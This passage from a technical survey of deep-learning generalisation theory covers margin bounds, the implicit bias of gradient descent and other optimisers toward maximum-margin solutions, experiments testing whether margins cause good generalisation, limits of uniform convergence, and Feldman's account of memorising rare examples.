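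The bound is very loose. For example, suppose a network has five layers of 1,000 units, its matrices are all rotations, the reference matrices are zero, and there are 50,000 inputs of length 1. The product of spectral norms is 1, but the other factor is $5^{3/2}\times1000$, or about 11,000. No margin can exceed $\sqrt2$, because the vector of scores has length at most 1. Without its logarithms and constants, the term with $R$ is therefore at least 35, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. It would fall below 1 only with more than 60 million examples. Zhao (2026) says more generally, in *From Approximation to Emergence*, that uniform convergence bounds, which cover every model in a class at once, can be valid but numerically loose for models that interpolate.

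Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the complexity of such networks, which grows with the product of spectral norms. An analysis of this type therefore cannot avoid the product, but it might be possible to improve the other factor. They used their bound to compare datasets rather than to compute error rates. Normalised margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and random labels reduced them on both. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth.

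The comparison was less clear for CIFAR-100, where margins were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though a network can learn something from CIFAR-100 and nothing from random labels. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had no visible effect on the margins. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether gradient descent finds large margins.

### Why gradient descent widens the margin

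The answer for linear classifiers came in the same year. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which adds $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for each example with raw margin $m$. If a boundary separates the classes, scaling up its weights always reduces this loss, but no finite weights bring it to zero. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects the predictions. Many directions separate the training set, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent with small enough steps always converges to the maximum-margin one, whatever the starting weights. This preference is an implicit bias because the loss has no explicit term for maximising the margin.

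Their argument has four steps:

1. Once the margins are large, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-m}$.
2. The examples closest to the boundary come to dominate. Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, derives the ratio between two examples' contributions. If the inputs have equal length and the normalised margins are 1 and 1.5, the ratio is $e^{-0.5\|w\|}$. It is 0.7% when $\|w\|=10$ and 0.005% when $\|w\|=20$.
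3. From then on, nearly all movement is a positive combination of the closest examples, each multiplied by its label. Earlier movement becomes negligible because the weights keep growing. The limiting direction is therefore a positive combination of the examples with the smallest margin, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin classifier and its support vectors.
4. If the smallest margin at time $t$ is $g$, it grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-g}$. The solution is $g\approx\log t$.

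The full result is

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution with its smallest margin set at 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction's error therefore shrinks only like $1/\log t$, while the loss falls like $1/t$.

The three points in the plane show how slow this is. The positive examples are $(1,0)$ and $(3,4)$, the negative one is $(-1,0)$, and the maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$. Suppose training starts from zero with no constant term, takes infinitely small steps and uses the loss $e^{-m}$, which is nearly the same as the logistic loss for large margins. Then $w_2$ converges to exactly $\tfrac{2}{11}\ln 6.5$, or about 0.34, while $w_1$ grows like $\ln(2t+1.5)$.

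| Training time $t$ | Angle from the maximum-margin direction | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| start | 39° | 3 |
| 10 | 6.3° | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.6° | 0.001 |
| $10^6$ | 1.3° | $10^{-6}$ |
| $10^9$ | 0.9° | $10^{-9}$ |

The classifier puts all three training points on the correct side from the first step, but it labels the query $(-0.5,4)$ positive until $t$ is about 7 and negative afterwards. Training can therefore change predictions on new inputs long after predictions on the training set have stopped changing.

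Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a case their theorem does not cover. The validation figures are for images not used in training.

| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

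The validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls. Growing weights enlarge every score, including those of misclassified images, and the logistic loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using the validation loss to decide when to stop training. The table is weaker evidence that widening margins improve predictions, because nearly all the improvement came before epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training images. The next 3,600 epochs reduced the error by only 0.2 points.

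The bias towards the maximum margin also depends on the loss. Soudry and colleagues report that losses with a heavier tail, such as one that falls like a power of $1/m$, do not lead to the maximum-margin direction. With these losses, the share of the gradient that comes from examples far from the decision boundary never shrinks to zero.

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains generalisation by combining this theorem with standard margin bounds. In this account, gradient descent finds the largest margin, and a large margin guarantees a low test error. However, the largest margin available may still be small. With a million weak coordinates, the maximum-margin classifier had an error of 4%, but its margin guaranteed only an error below about 95%, so this explanation would not have accounted for most of the classifier's accuracy.

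### Homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to deep networks. A network $f(x;\theta)$ with weights $\theta$ is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. ReLU networks with $L$ layers qualify if they have no constant terms or skip connections, so residual networks do not. For two classes, the normalised margin is

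$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i y_i f(x_i;\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

This quantity can fall briefly during training, so Lyu and Li follow a smoothed version of it,

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)}{\|\theta\|^L},\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_i e^{-y_i f(x_i;\theta)}.$$

The smoothed margin is at most $\log n/\|\theta\|^L$ below the true margin, and this gap vanishes as the weights grow. Once $\mathcal L$ is below 1, every training example is classified correctly, and $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases after that if the training steps are infinitely small. The proof splits the movement of the weights into growth in length and change of direction. Growth in length reduces the loss fast enough to keep $\tilde\gamma$ from falling, and any change of direction raises it.

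Lyu and Li prove that any direction the weights settle into is a stationary point of the problem of minimising $\|\theta\|^2$ subject to $y_if(x_i;\theta)\geq1$ for every example. A linear classifier has only one such point, the global maximum of the margin, but a network can have others. Take two positive examples of length 1 at an angle of 100°, and a network that sums two ReLU units with positive output weights. Suppose each unit's incoming weights initially point at a different example. Each unit is then inactive on the other's example and is trained only on its own, and the normalised margin approaches 0.25. A single unit pointing halfway between the examples would achieve 0.32, but training never reaches that solution because no small change to the two units' weights increases the margin.

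A stationary point may not even be a local maximum. Sutherland expects gradient descent to reach a local maximum in most cases, but notes that it sometimes doesn't. The theorem for ordinary ReLU networks assumes infinitely small steps, and the version with finite steps requires smooth activation functions.

Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST to see how fast the margin grows. With a constant step size, the normalised margin was only about 0.0002 after 10,000 epochs. When they enlarged the steps as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below $10^{-800}$. Longer training also made the networks more robust to small changes in training and test images.

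The margin that gradient descent enlarges is not quite the one in Bartlett and colleagues' bound. Lyu and Li divide by a power of the length of all the weights together, whereas the bound uses a product of spectral norms and a further factor. The two are related, because a matrix's spectral norm is at most the length of its list of entries. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then gives

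$$\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_\sigma\leq\frac{\|\theta\|^L}{L^{L/2}} .$$

A large margin in Lyu and Li's sense therefore implies a large margin relative to the product of spectral norms. The converse is false, and neither result limits the other factor in the bound, so training that increases Lyu and Li's margin does not necessarily improve the guarantee on test error.

### Which margin Adam and Muon favour

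Most large networks are trained with other optimisers. Adam, the most common, rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient. Muon, a newer method for weight matrices, adjusts each update so that it stretches all directions equally. Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that Adam and Muon are biased towards different kinds of margin in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

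| Optimiser | Measure of the size of the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | length of all the weights together |
| Adam | largest single weight |
| Muon | largest spectral norm of any layer |

All three approximately take the step that reduces the loss fastest among steps of a given size, but they measure size differently. Over a long run, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the margin under the same measure. The proofs assume that this direction converges, that the learning rate decays and that the activation functions are smooth. Gronich and Vardi trained small networks to separate odd from even digits, using 2,048 MNIST images. They also tested Signum, a simpler method than Adam that uses only the signs of the smoothed gradient. Gradient descent and Muon each achieved the largest margin by their own measure. When size was measured by the largest weight,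 Signum achieved the largest margin, followed closely by Adam.

These theorems describe idealised versions of the optimisers. The standard implementation of Muon divides the gradient $G$ by $\|G\|+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, and then applies a polynomial five times to approximately equalise the stretching. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that in linear classification this version ends at the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. Once the gradient is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the division gives almost exactly $G/\varepsilon$. The polynomial multiplies such small inputs by a constant, so the update becomes a gradient descent step.

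Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero does not restore the bias of idealised Muon. Wu and colleagues consider a single positive example, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent from zero keeps the two diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while idealised Muon makes them equal. When Muon uses a simpler polynomial for a fixed number of rounds, the ratio ends between 1 and 2, so the result does not have the largest margin by either measure. Letting the number of rounds grow slowly during training recovers the idealised result.

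Adam has a similar constant, and earlier work that included it found a bias towards the same margin that gradient descent favours. Gronich and Vardi leave it out because it is usually negligible throughout a real training run. Both analyses can be correct, since they describe the limit of endless training, and a real run may stop before the constant matters.

The margin account's claim that training maximises the margin is therefore incomplete without a specified optimiser and norm. Proving which margin an optimiser favours also doesn't show that this margin predicts test error, and researchers later ran experiments to try to measure that relationship directly.

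### The weights as a sum over training examples

At the stationary points that gradient descent approaches, the weights have a simple form. After rescaling so that the smallest margin is 1, they satisfy

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta),\qquad\lambda_i\geq0,$$

and $\lambda_i$ is zero for every example whose margin exceeds 1. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$ lists how much the output on example $i$ changes per unit change in each weight. For a linear classifier it is just $x_i$, and the equation becomes the support-vector formula. In a deep network, the examples on the margin play the role of support vectors, and the weights retain a trace of each one with a non-zero $\lambda_i$.

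The equation also turns the network into a comparison with stored examples. In a homogeneous network, $L\,f(x;\theta)$ equals the dot product of $\theta$ with $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$. Substituting the sum for $\theta$ gives

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac1L\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\;\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta).$$

This is a kernel machine with a similarity measure related to Domingos's. Its coefficients are fixed, unlike his, so it is much closer to an ordinary kernel machine. Lyu and Li prove that the solution is the maximum-margin classifier for this kernel. The kernel still depends on the trained weights, and therefore on the training set.

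In the example with two ReLU units, the solution with the smaller margin has a separate unit pointing at each training example, like a small look-up table. The solution with the larger margin has a single unit pointing at their average. Both have the form of the sum above, so the formula does not determine whether a network has kept its examples apart or merged what they share.

The trace can be detailed enough to reveal some of the training data. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) used the equation to recover dozens of training images, nearly pixel-perfect. However, *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that such attacks work only on simple models trained on at most a few thousand examples.

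### Networks drawn at random

In all these theorems, the useful bias comes from the optimiser. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, asked how well a network would predict if its training had no such bias. Their learner draws weights uniformly at random from a bounded range and accepts them only if the network fits every training label to within a small tolerance. Nobody could run this procedure on a large network, because almost every draw would fail, but the accepted networks can still be analysed.

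Suppose a small ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ closely matches the rule that generates the labels, and the learner uses a larger network of width $W$ and depth $D$. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the accepted network errs by more than the tolerance is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}\right).$$

The large network has about $W^2D$ weights, or about ten million if $W=1000$ and $D=10$. If a network with $w=10$ and $d=2$ explains the data, $wdWD$ is only 200,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a few million examples, fewer than the number of weights, are then enough for a low error. The learner does not need to be given $w$ or $d$.

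The reason is that good solutions fill much more of the space of weights than bad ones do. The large network can contain a copy of the small one in the first $w$ units of each layer, with the constant terms of the other units set low enough to switch them off. The weights leading out of those units then have no effect and can take any allowed value. Only about $wWD$ weights have to stay within narrow intervals. If each interval covers $1/q$ of the allowed range, these copies of the small network fill at least $q^{-wWD}$ of the space.

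A network that errs on a share $t$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-t)^n\leq e^{-tn}$. On average, networks that are this bad and still fit the training set therefore fill at most $e^{-tn}$ of the space. The chance of drawing one is at most about

$$q^{wWD}\,e^{-tn},$$

which becomes tiny once $t$ is somewhat larger than $wWD\ln q/n$. The depth $d$ enters through $\ln q$, because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer and the intervals have to be narrower in a deeper network.

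Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets with $m$ corrupted labels, all of which the network must fit. Their proof adds units that produce a narrow spike at each corrupted example, much like the spikes in Wyner and colleagues' account of random forests. The bound becomes $\tilde O(W(wD+m)d/n)$, which is at least of order $W\epsilon$ if a fixed share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound gives no guarantee unless fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong, so it explains much less about noisy data than the neighbour rules of Belkin and colleagues do.

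The theorem weakens a common argument for the margin mechanism, that only the optimiser's bias could pick out the good solutions among so many bad ones. When a small network explains the data, the good solutions can be the large majority, and an optimiser with no bias towards wide margins would usually find one. But Madhow and Wang do not analyse the margins of the networks they draw, so their result does not show that networks with small margins generalise. It also does not show that gradient descent gets its accuracy in the same way. Their guarantee gets worse in proportion to the large network's width, whereas the margin bound depends on width only through the weights' norms and a logarithm.

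The optimiser provably affects generalisation in some problems. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which the learner recovers a large matrix from a few measurements by writing it as a product of other matrices. This is equivalent to training a network without activation functions. The paper proves that in some cases, randomly drawn solutions that fit the measurements generalise worse than those gradient descent finds.

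## Experiments on whether margins cause good generalisation, 2018 to 2025

From 2018, researchers looked for a link between a network's margins and its accuracy on new data. At first they measured margins in many trained networks, and later they set the margin themselves.

### Predicting the gap from measured margins

For *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Yiding Jiang and three colleagues at Google trained 756 image classifiers and tried to predict each one's generalisation gap from its margins on the training set. The exact distance to a deep network's boundary is intractable, so they approximated it by

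$$d \approx \frac{f_i(x^l)-f_j(x^l)}{\|\nabla_{x^l} f_i(x^l)-\nabla_{x^l} f_j(x^l)\|} .$$

Here $x^l$ is the output of layer $l$ for one training example (layer 0 is the image itself), $f_i$ is the score of the correct class, and $f_j$ is the highest score among the other classes. The numerator is the raw margin, and the denominator is how fast the margin changes as $x^l$ changes. They divided each distance by the overall spread of the layer's outputs to remove the effect of scale.

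They summarised the distances at each of four layers with five numbers, such as the median and quartiles, and fitted a linear regression to predict the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the gap that the regression accounts for. For the last column, they fitted the regression to 90% of the networks and tested it on the rest.

| Networks | Number | Range of gaps (points) | Adjusted $R^2$ | $R^2$ on held-out networks |
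|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 1 to 35 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 6 to 13.5 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 1 to 75 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The spectrally normalised output margins of Bartlett and colleagues gave an adjusted $R^2$ of only 0.73 on the convolutional networks.

Margins therefore predict the gap well, but the regression does not test whether wider margins are better. Some of its coefficients are positive and others are negative. For the convolutional networks, a larger median distance at the input layer lowers the predicted gap, while a larger third quartile raises it. A network with 85% test accuracy had wider margins at the hidden layers than one with 55%, but slightly narrower margins at the input layer. It is also unsettled which layer to use. For the tasks in *Input margins can predict generalization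 too* (2023), the mean margin at the first hidden layer was a better predictor than the mean over all the hidden layers. Some of the small gaps are artificial, because the Google team produced them with heavy weight penalties that lowered training accuracy.

Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, trained 100 networks of one design to tell cars from birds, varying only the scale of the random starting weights. Networks with a larger area under the curve of sorted, normalised margins had lower test error, and those with many examples near the smallest margin had higher error.

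They also continued training on CIFAR-10 after a network had fitted all 50,000 images, using only the 200 images with the smallest margins. In the best case, test accuracy fell by 0.18 points, but with other step sizes and batch sizes it fell by as much as 25 points. The best case resembles a support vector machine, in which examples far from the boundary have no influence. However, the network had already learned from the other 49,800 images, so the result does not show that 200 would have been enough from the start. Chance also affects which examples end up near the boundary. Two networks trained to tell cars from birds, which differed only in their random starting weights, had similar test errors of 3.5% and 4.7% but shared only about 60% of their 200 smallest-margin images.

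Correlations like these can mislead if some setting affects both the margin and the test error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce this problem by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks, stopping each at the same training loss, and comparing networks that differed in only one of seven settings. They illustrated the problem with a measure that records a network's depth and is otherwise random. Its rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.36 across all the networks, but 0.11 when they averaged over the one-setting comparisons.

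Of the 40 measures they tested, those based on sharpness (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly) predicted generalisation best. A bound based on the product of spectral norms, similar to Bartlett and colleagues', had a strong negative correlation with generalisation, so networks with worse guarantees tended to generalise better. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) later added corrupted test images and found that a measure's success on clean images did not reliably carry over to corrupted ones.

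### Setting the margin directly

Farhang and colleagues controlled the margin instead of measuring whatever training produced, much as other researchers have tested the memory account by suppressing memorisation. Their recipe has three parts:

1. Rescale every input to the same length.
2. Train with the loss $\sum_i (f(x_i)-\alpha y_i)^2$, which is zero only if every training example has a raw margin of exactly $\alpha$.
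3. After each training step, rescale each layer's weight matrix so that the sum of its squared entries stays fixed.

Steps 1 and 3 fix the size of the inputs and weights, so once the loss reaches zero, the target $\alpha$ determines the normalised margin of every training example.

They first reproduced Bartlett and colleagues' finding on 1,000 MNIST digits. Without step 3, a network trained on true labels had larger spectrally normalised margins than one trained on random labels. They then applied the full recipe, with a target of 1 for the true labels and 100 for the random ones. The network trained on random labels now had the larger normalised margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, which is chance, compared with 81% for the network trained on true labels.

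A wide normalised margin is therefore not sufficient for good generalisation. The reversal doesn't contradict Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the error. The margin account also requires a comparison between networks that fit the same labels, and these networks fit different labels. Both targets were probably far below the largest margin available. The networks had 5,000 units per layer, and weights that obey step 3 can make each layer after the first multiply a simple signal by 35 or more, so four such layers can multiply it by over a million.

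To remove the objection about different labels, Farhang and colleagues next trained two networks of the same design on the same 500 correctly labelled digits, with the same target margin. One network also had to fit 1,000 randomly labelled digits. The two networks had nearly the same normalised margins on the 500 shared digits, but test accuracy was 81% for the network without the extra digits and 35% for the one with them. If a bound covers every network and depends only on the size of the weights and the margins on those 500 digits, it must allow for the second network's 65% error, so it cannot guarantee a lower error for the first.

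In another experiment they drew random weights until a network classified five training images correctly, then trained a second network by gradient descent to give the same scores on those images. They repeated this 1,000 times for each network width. At some widths, the average test accuracy of the randomly drawn networks differed significantly from that of the trained ones, although their margins and weight norms matched. The difference must come from how each procedure chose the weights, but results from five training examples are weak evidence about networks used in practice.

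Farhang and colleagues got a positive result with more ordinary training. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled digits and changed the normalised margin by varying the scale of the starting weights, by varying the target margin with the weights left free, and by using the full recipe. Test accuracy rose with the normalised margin each time. When they plotted test accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' norms, the three curves nearly coincided. If the scale of the starting weights had been the cause, changing the target margin alone should not have produced the same curve. This is good evidence that the normalised margin can affect accuracy, at least for small networks on an easy task.

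### How a wider margin could help

Farhang and colleagues explain the positive result with a model of very wide networks. Draw all the weights at random, with $\sigma$ setting their scale in each of $L$ layers, and keep only networks that give every training example a score of $\gamma$ in the direction of its label. In the limit of infinite width, the scores of these networks for a new input $x$ follow a bell curve with

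$$\text{mean } \gamma\,C_1(x),\qquad \text{standard deviation } \sigma^L\sqrt{C_2(x)} .$$

$C_1(x)$ is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the inputs are to $x$ and to one another. $C_2(x)$ depends on the inputs but not the labels. The ratio $\gamma/\sigma^L$ acts as the normalised margin.

A wider margin makes a network more likely to give the same label as the mean. For example, if $C_1/\sqrt{C_2}$ is 0.5 for some input, a network drawn in this way agrees with the mean 52% of the time at a normalised margin of 0.1, 69% of the time at 1, and almost always at 10. The mean comes from comparing the input with stored examples, so in this model the two accounts describe different parts of one prediction. Similarity to the training data determines the mean's label, and a wider margin makes random variation less likely to change it.

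The model also explains the failures. When labels are random, the mean is useless, so following it more closely cannot help. In the experiment with 500 shared digits, the 1,000 randomly labelled digits would change the mean but not the margin.

Averaging the scores of $m$ networks divides the random variation by $\sqrt m$, so averaging 100 networks should help as much as a tenfold wider margin. Farhang and colleagues tested this further prediction on networks trained to separate odd from even digits. Averages of small-margin networks reached the accuracy of single networks with large margins.

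### Norms that change when the test error does not

Step 3 of the recipe holds the weights at a fixed size, which ordinary training does not. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures based on trained weights are fragile, meaning that small changes in training alter them greatly but barely affect test error. One of their main examples is the path norm. It is the square root of S/n, where n is the number of training examples and S is the sum, over every path from input to output, of the product of the squared weights along that path. Dividing the path norm by the margin gives roughly the inverse of a normalised margin.

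They computed both quantities for ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on small images of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. Switching to Adam reduced it to around 0.1, with no steady trend. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and a million for small training sets, and it fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. Dividing by the margin did not remove these swings, even though the test error barely changed between the optimiser settings.

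The trend with label noise can also reverse, depending on the learning rate. Using momentum and 10,000 training images, Zhang and Louis found that as the share of wrong labels rose, the path norm fell at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1. Someone who tested only one of these rates could mistake the result for a general effect of harder data on the norm.

One possible cause is that many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights before them. If they cancel it completely, multiplying all the weights by ten leaves every score unchanged. For such networks, Zhang and Louis prove that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay is exactly equivalent to one in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay varies. After $t$ steps both networks compute the same function, but the weights in the second are $\alpha^{-t}$ times as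 large, for a constant $\alpha$ below 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, they are about 38,000 times as large after 100 steps. The scores of such a network don't grow with the weights, so dividing its margins by a norm introduces a dependence on scale instead of removing one.

Most of this evidence counts against the norm, not the margin. During training, the inverse of the raw margin dropped quickly and then levelled off with both Adam and momentum, while several norms kept drifting under Adam. The inverse margin was less steady across training-set sizes, where a change of learning rate added a kink that did not appear in the accuracy. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability alone does not show that a measure is useful. The number of weights in a network is perfectly stable under all their tests but is a poor guide to generalisation.

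### Bounds that cover too much

Norms can also make a bound worse as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99% of the training examples had a raw margin of at least 10. With $n$ training examples, the test error fell roughly like $n^{-0.43}$, but Bartlett and colleagues' bound grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the error by more than two-thirds and makes the bound more than six times as large. This experiment used a batch size of one, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

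Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence and proved their point with a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part and $D$ coordinates of random noise. The signal points one way for positive examples and the opposite way for negative ones. The weights start at zero and training takes one step per example, so the final weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

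With the lengths they chose, the signal adds 4 to every example's score in the correct direction. The weights also contain each training example's own noise, which adds about 32 more to that example's score but not to a new example's. If $D$ is 1,000 times the number of training examples, the stored noise changes a new example's score by about 1 in either direction, so the classifier is wrong on roughly one new example in 25,000.

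Suppose we reverse the noise in every training example and leave the signal and label alone. Each score becomes about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. The altered dataset is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

Uniform convergence therefore cannot give a useful guarantee here. Such a guarantee must hold for all the classifiers it covers at once, on nearly every dataset that could occur. The classifier above has almost zero true error but 100% error on the altered dataset, so the guaranteed difference between the two cannot be much below 1. Allowing the guarantee to ignore a small share of datasets does not help, because every dataset is the altered version of another. Nor does restricting it to the classifiers that training produces, all of which have very low test error.

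Theorists had long considered uniform convergence a poor tool for nearest-neighbour rules, which can fit any labels. Nagarajan and Kolter's example shows that it can fail even for a flat boundary. They found the same pattern in a wide ReLU network trained to separate points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1. The network classified random new points well. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of the moved points wrong, because its boundary had bent around the training points.

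Their theorem covers two-sided guarantees, which also limit how much worse a classifier can do on a sample than on new data. It doesn't cover training with an explicit penalty on the weights, a limitation that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats. The theorem also doesn't show whether margins help, since it rules out only one way of proving that they do.

### Maximum margins and merely large ones

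Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, took another approach to almost the same linear problem. Each input is $x=y\mu+\xi$, where $y$ is the label, $\mu$ is a fixed direction of length 1, and $\xi$ is random noise perpendicular to $\mu$, with a typical size of $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Two directions separate the training set. The first is the signal $\mu$, which gives every example a margin of 1. The second, $w_b$, is the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, then scaled to length 1. It gives every training example a margin of about $\sqrt{d\sigma^2/n}$ but contains no information about new inputs.

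The maximum-margin classifier combines the two directions. For $w=a\mu+bw_b$ with $a^2+b^2=1$, the training margin is about $a+b\sqrt{d\sigma^2/n}$, which is largest when $a$ and $b$ are proportional to the margins that $\mu$ and $w_b$ have alone. Suppose $n=1{,}000$, $d=100{,}000$ and $\sigma=0.2$, so $w_b$ has a margin of 2. The best combination then has twice as much $w_b$ as $\mu$ and a margin of $\sqrt5$, about 2.24. Other combinations do as follows.

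| Classifier | Share of the maximum margin | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 45% | 0% |
| Best combination with its signal reversed | 60% | 99.4% |
| Stored noise only | 89% | 50% |
| Slightly too much stored noise | 99% | 5% |
| Best combination | 100% | 0.6% |

A larger margin does not always mean a lower error here. The only perfect classifier has the smallest margin, smaller even than that of a classifier that is wrong almost every time. The maximum-margin classifier is still good. About 80% of its score on a training example comes from stored noise, but on a new input the signal contributes 0.45 and the noise only about 0.18 in either direction.

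The table also shows why ordinary margin bounds fail. Suppose an error bound of the form $G/\gamma^2$ holds for all these classifiers. It must be at least 99.4% for the classifier with the reversed signal, whose margin is 0.6 times the maximum. At the maximum margin, the bound is therefore at least $0.6^2\times99.4\%$, or 36%, although the true error is 0.6%. Glasgow and colleagues prove a general version for bounds that fall as any fixed power of the margin. They also extend Nagarajan and Kolter's result to one-sided guarantees, provided the guarantee has to work for both a problem and the same problem with the signal reversed.

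Their positive theorem is that, with enough dimensions and low enough noise in each, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum has a low test error. A classifier that uses none of the signal cannot come that close, because using some would widen its margin. In the example, a classifier that uses only stored noise reaches just 89% of the maximum margin.

This theorem supports the part of the margin account that credits training with finding the maximum margin. Nagarajan and Kolter's result had left that part without a proof in such cases, and Glasgow and colleagues prove it without relying on uniform convergence. The theorem does not support the broader claim that error falls as the margin grows. It depends on how close the margin comes to the largest one possible for that training set, which a comparison of normalised margins across networks or datasets does not measure.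 That may be why Farhang and colleagues could raise the margin on random labels a hundredfold without any benefit.

Glasgow and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a two-layer network on a problem that no flat boundary can solve. Positive examples lie around two opposite points, and negative ones around another two at right angles to them. The theorem applies to units that raise the output of a ReLU to a power between 1 and 2. For ordinary ReLUs, they find no range of noise levels in which uniform convergence fails but near-maximum margins still guarantee a low error.

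Training also has to get close to the maximum margin. This is hard for deep networks, because gradient descent widens their margins slowly and can settle at a stationary point where the margin is smaller.

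## Memorising rare examples, from 2019

Margin theory is meant to explain which classifier training produces, out of the many that fit the training set. Feldman objects that it does not explain why accurate classifiers fit the training set so closely even when their test error is high. In a training set of $n$ images, fitting one odd or mislabelled image lowers the training error in a margin bound by only $1/n$. Bending the boundary around that image can easily shrink the margin enough to raise the rest of the bound by more than that. A learner that minimised the bound would therefore often misclassify such images, but networks fit them.

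On many benchmarks, the most accurate classifiers are ones that fit every training example. Gradient descent on the logistic loss could explain why they fit everything, because it continues until they do, but not why they are the most accurate. Feldman finds a similar gap in the work on harmless interpolation, because other methods do equally well on the same problems without fitting the noise. His own explanation is that real data have a long tail of many rare kinds of example, which each appear once or a few times but together make up much of the dataset.

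### Measuring label memorisation

Let $S$ be the training set, $A$ the training algorithm, and $S^{\setminus i}$ the training set without example $i$. The memorisation score of that example is

$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The probabilities reflect the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. If 98% of networks trained with an odd photograph of a bee classify it as a bee, but only 30% of networks trained without it do, the score is 0.68.

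The average score over the training set has the same expected value as the generalisation gap. The first probability averages to the training accuracy. The second averages to the test accuracy of models trained on $n-1$ examples, because each example is new to the model that labels it. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24. Any model with a large gap has memorised many labels in this sense, but this leaves open whether accurate models need to memorise them.

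### The cost of not fitting rare examples

In Feldman's basic model, the inputs fall into $N$ kinds, such as close-ups of one species of bird. Inputs of the same kind share a label, and for many kinds the learner cannot work out the label without seeing an example. Nor does it know how common each kind is. He proves that

$$\text{expected test error}\;\geq\;\text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[m_1],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

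where $m_1$ is the number of training examples that are the only one of their kind and that the trained classifier gets wrong, and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind.

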